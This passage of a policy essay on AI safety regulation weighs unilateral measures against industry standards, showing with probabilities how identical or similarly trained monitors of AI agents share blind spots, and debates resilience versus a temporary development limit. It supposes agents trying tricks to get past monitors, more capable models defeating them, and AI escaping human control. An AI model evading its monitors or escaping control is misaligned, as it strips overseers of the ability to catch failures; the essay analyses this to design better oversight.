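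A quick way to tell which mistake is more likely is to imagine that half of the companies ignore the measure. If it would still do about half as much good, a company can start immediately, but if it would do almost no good, the company should put most of its effort into an agreement. Cotra recommends both approaches for loss of control. She thinks companies should slow down by themselves as far as safety requires, but that lasting protection will probably need common technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries.

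### When a common rule makes things worse

Suppose an AI agent's actions pass through three monitors, run by the developer, the deployer and the company that rents out the computers. Each monitor misses 10 percent of failures. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 percent of failures (0.1³) get past all three. If a regulation requires everyone to install the same monitor, all three miss the same failures, and 10 percent get through.

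Partial overlap in what the monitors miss is nearly as harmful. If the monitors differ but all share a blind spot covering 5 percent of failures, together they will miss slightly more than 5 percent, about 50 times as many as if they were independent. Three products from different suppliers may share such a blind spot if the suppliers trained them on the same examples.

The comparison changes if three companies each use one monitor to watch their own agents. Suppose the same dangerous trick is tried at all three:

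| | Three independent monitors | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| The trick gets past at least one | 27.1% | 10% |
| The trick gets past all three | 0.1% | 10% |

The companies are safer with the shared design if a single escape could cause a catastrophe, but much safer with different monitors if society can recover from one escape and not from three at once. A regulator therefore has to know what kind of disaster it is trying to prevent before it standardises monitors.

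A common rule can often leave room for individual choice by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, it might require every company's monitor to catch 95 percent of planted failures but let each company decide how to build its monitor. Inspectors would have to keep changing the planted failures, because otherwise every company would train its monitor to pass the same test.

Evaluators can share blind spots too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. METR corrected itself when it saw the data, but an industry that relied on one evaluator would repeat that evaluator's mistakes wherever the data was less clear. OpenAI's use of four organisations is welcome for this reason, even though each has narrow access.

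A common rule can also make a poor standard hard to change. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so a detailed test that legislators adopted now might soon be obsolete. A company that had built its procedures around the test would then have a reason to oppose replacing it.

Companies may also treat a required document as a formality. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law, while the one it takes seriously is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The public can still hold the company to the framework the law requires, but the better safeguards may be in the policy the law doesn't cover.

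An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a standard. Continued liability would also help. Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that knew its monitor had a serious flaw would risk a lawsuit even if the monitor passed the official test.

The greatest danger of some common rules is the power they give to whoever applies them. An official who can decide when each company may use its newest model can favour an ally or punish a critic, and a company with friends in government can use the rule against a newcomer. Published criteria, a right of appeal and several independent evaluators would reduce this danger, but they would also slow decisions, which could matter in an emergency.

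### Many defences or a common limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the broadest case for many separate defences in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect organisations to take decades to use it fully. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, instead of depending on a few companies to keep dangerous models under control.

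Their argument rests partly on where misuse can be detected. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster. An email filter can check who sent the email and where its links lead, and a bank can stop a suspicious payment even if the email gets through. Both defences work whichever model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI, all of which would be useful even if their forecast proved wrong.

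In November 2026, the two wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. The three accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

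People who fear loss of control doubt there will be time to recover. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently predict, even for the next few months, whether self-improvement will suddenly produce AI that could topple governments or overpower humanity. If it did, one developer's mistake would be enough for a society to lose control, even if it had excellent email filters and well-trained overseers in its hospitals.

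Combining defences also helps less against an opponent that can defeat each of them. Suppose a more capable AI model raises the share of failures that each of the three independent monitors misses from 10 percent to 60 percent. Together they would miss about 22 percent of failures instead of 0.1 percent. That is over 200 times as many, although each monitor alone would miss only six times as many.

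The two sides disagree more about how fast and suddenly AI will become dangerous than about oversight. Both have reason to want incident reports, overseers with real authority and evaluators who can publish what they find. A speed limit is harder to justify if people and organisations already slow AI's effects, and much easier if a few months of automated research could advance AI too fast for any other defence to keep up.

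METR's findings at Anthropic give some support for a limit, because the acceleration is real and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that forecast, and faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI is about to overpower anyone. A short, renewable waiting period would suit this uncertainty better than a permanent ceiling. It would give banks, hospitals and software companies time to strengthen their own defences, and would lapse unless legislators found new evidence for keeping it.
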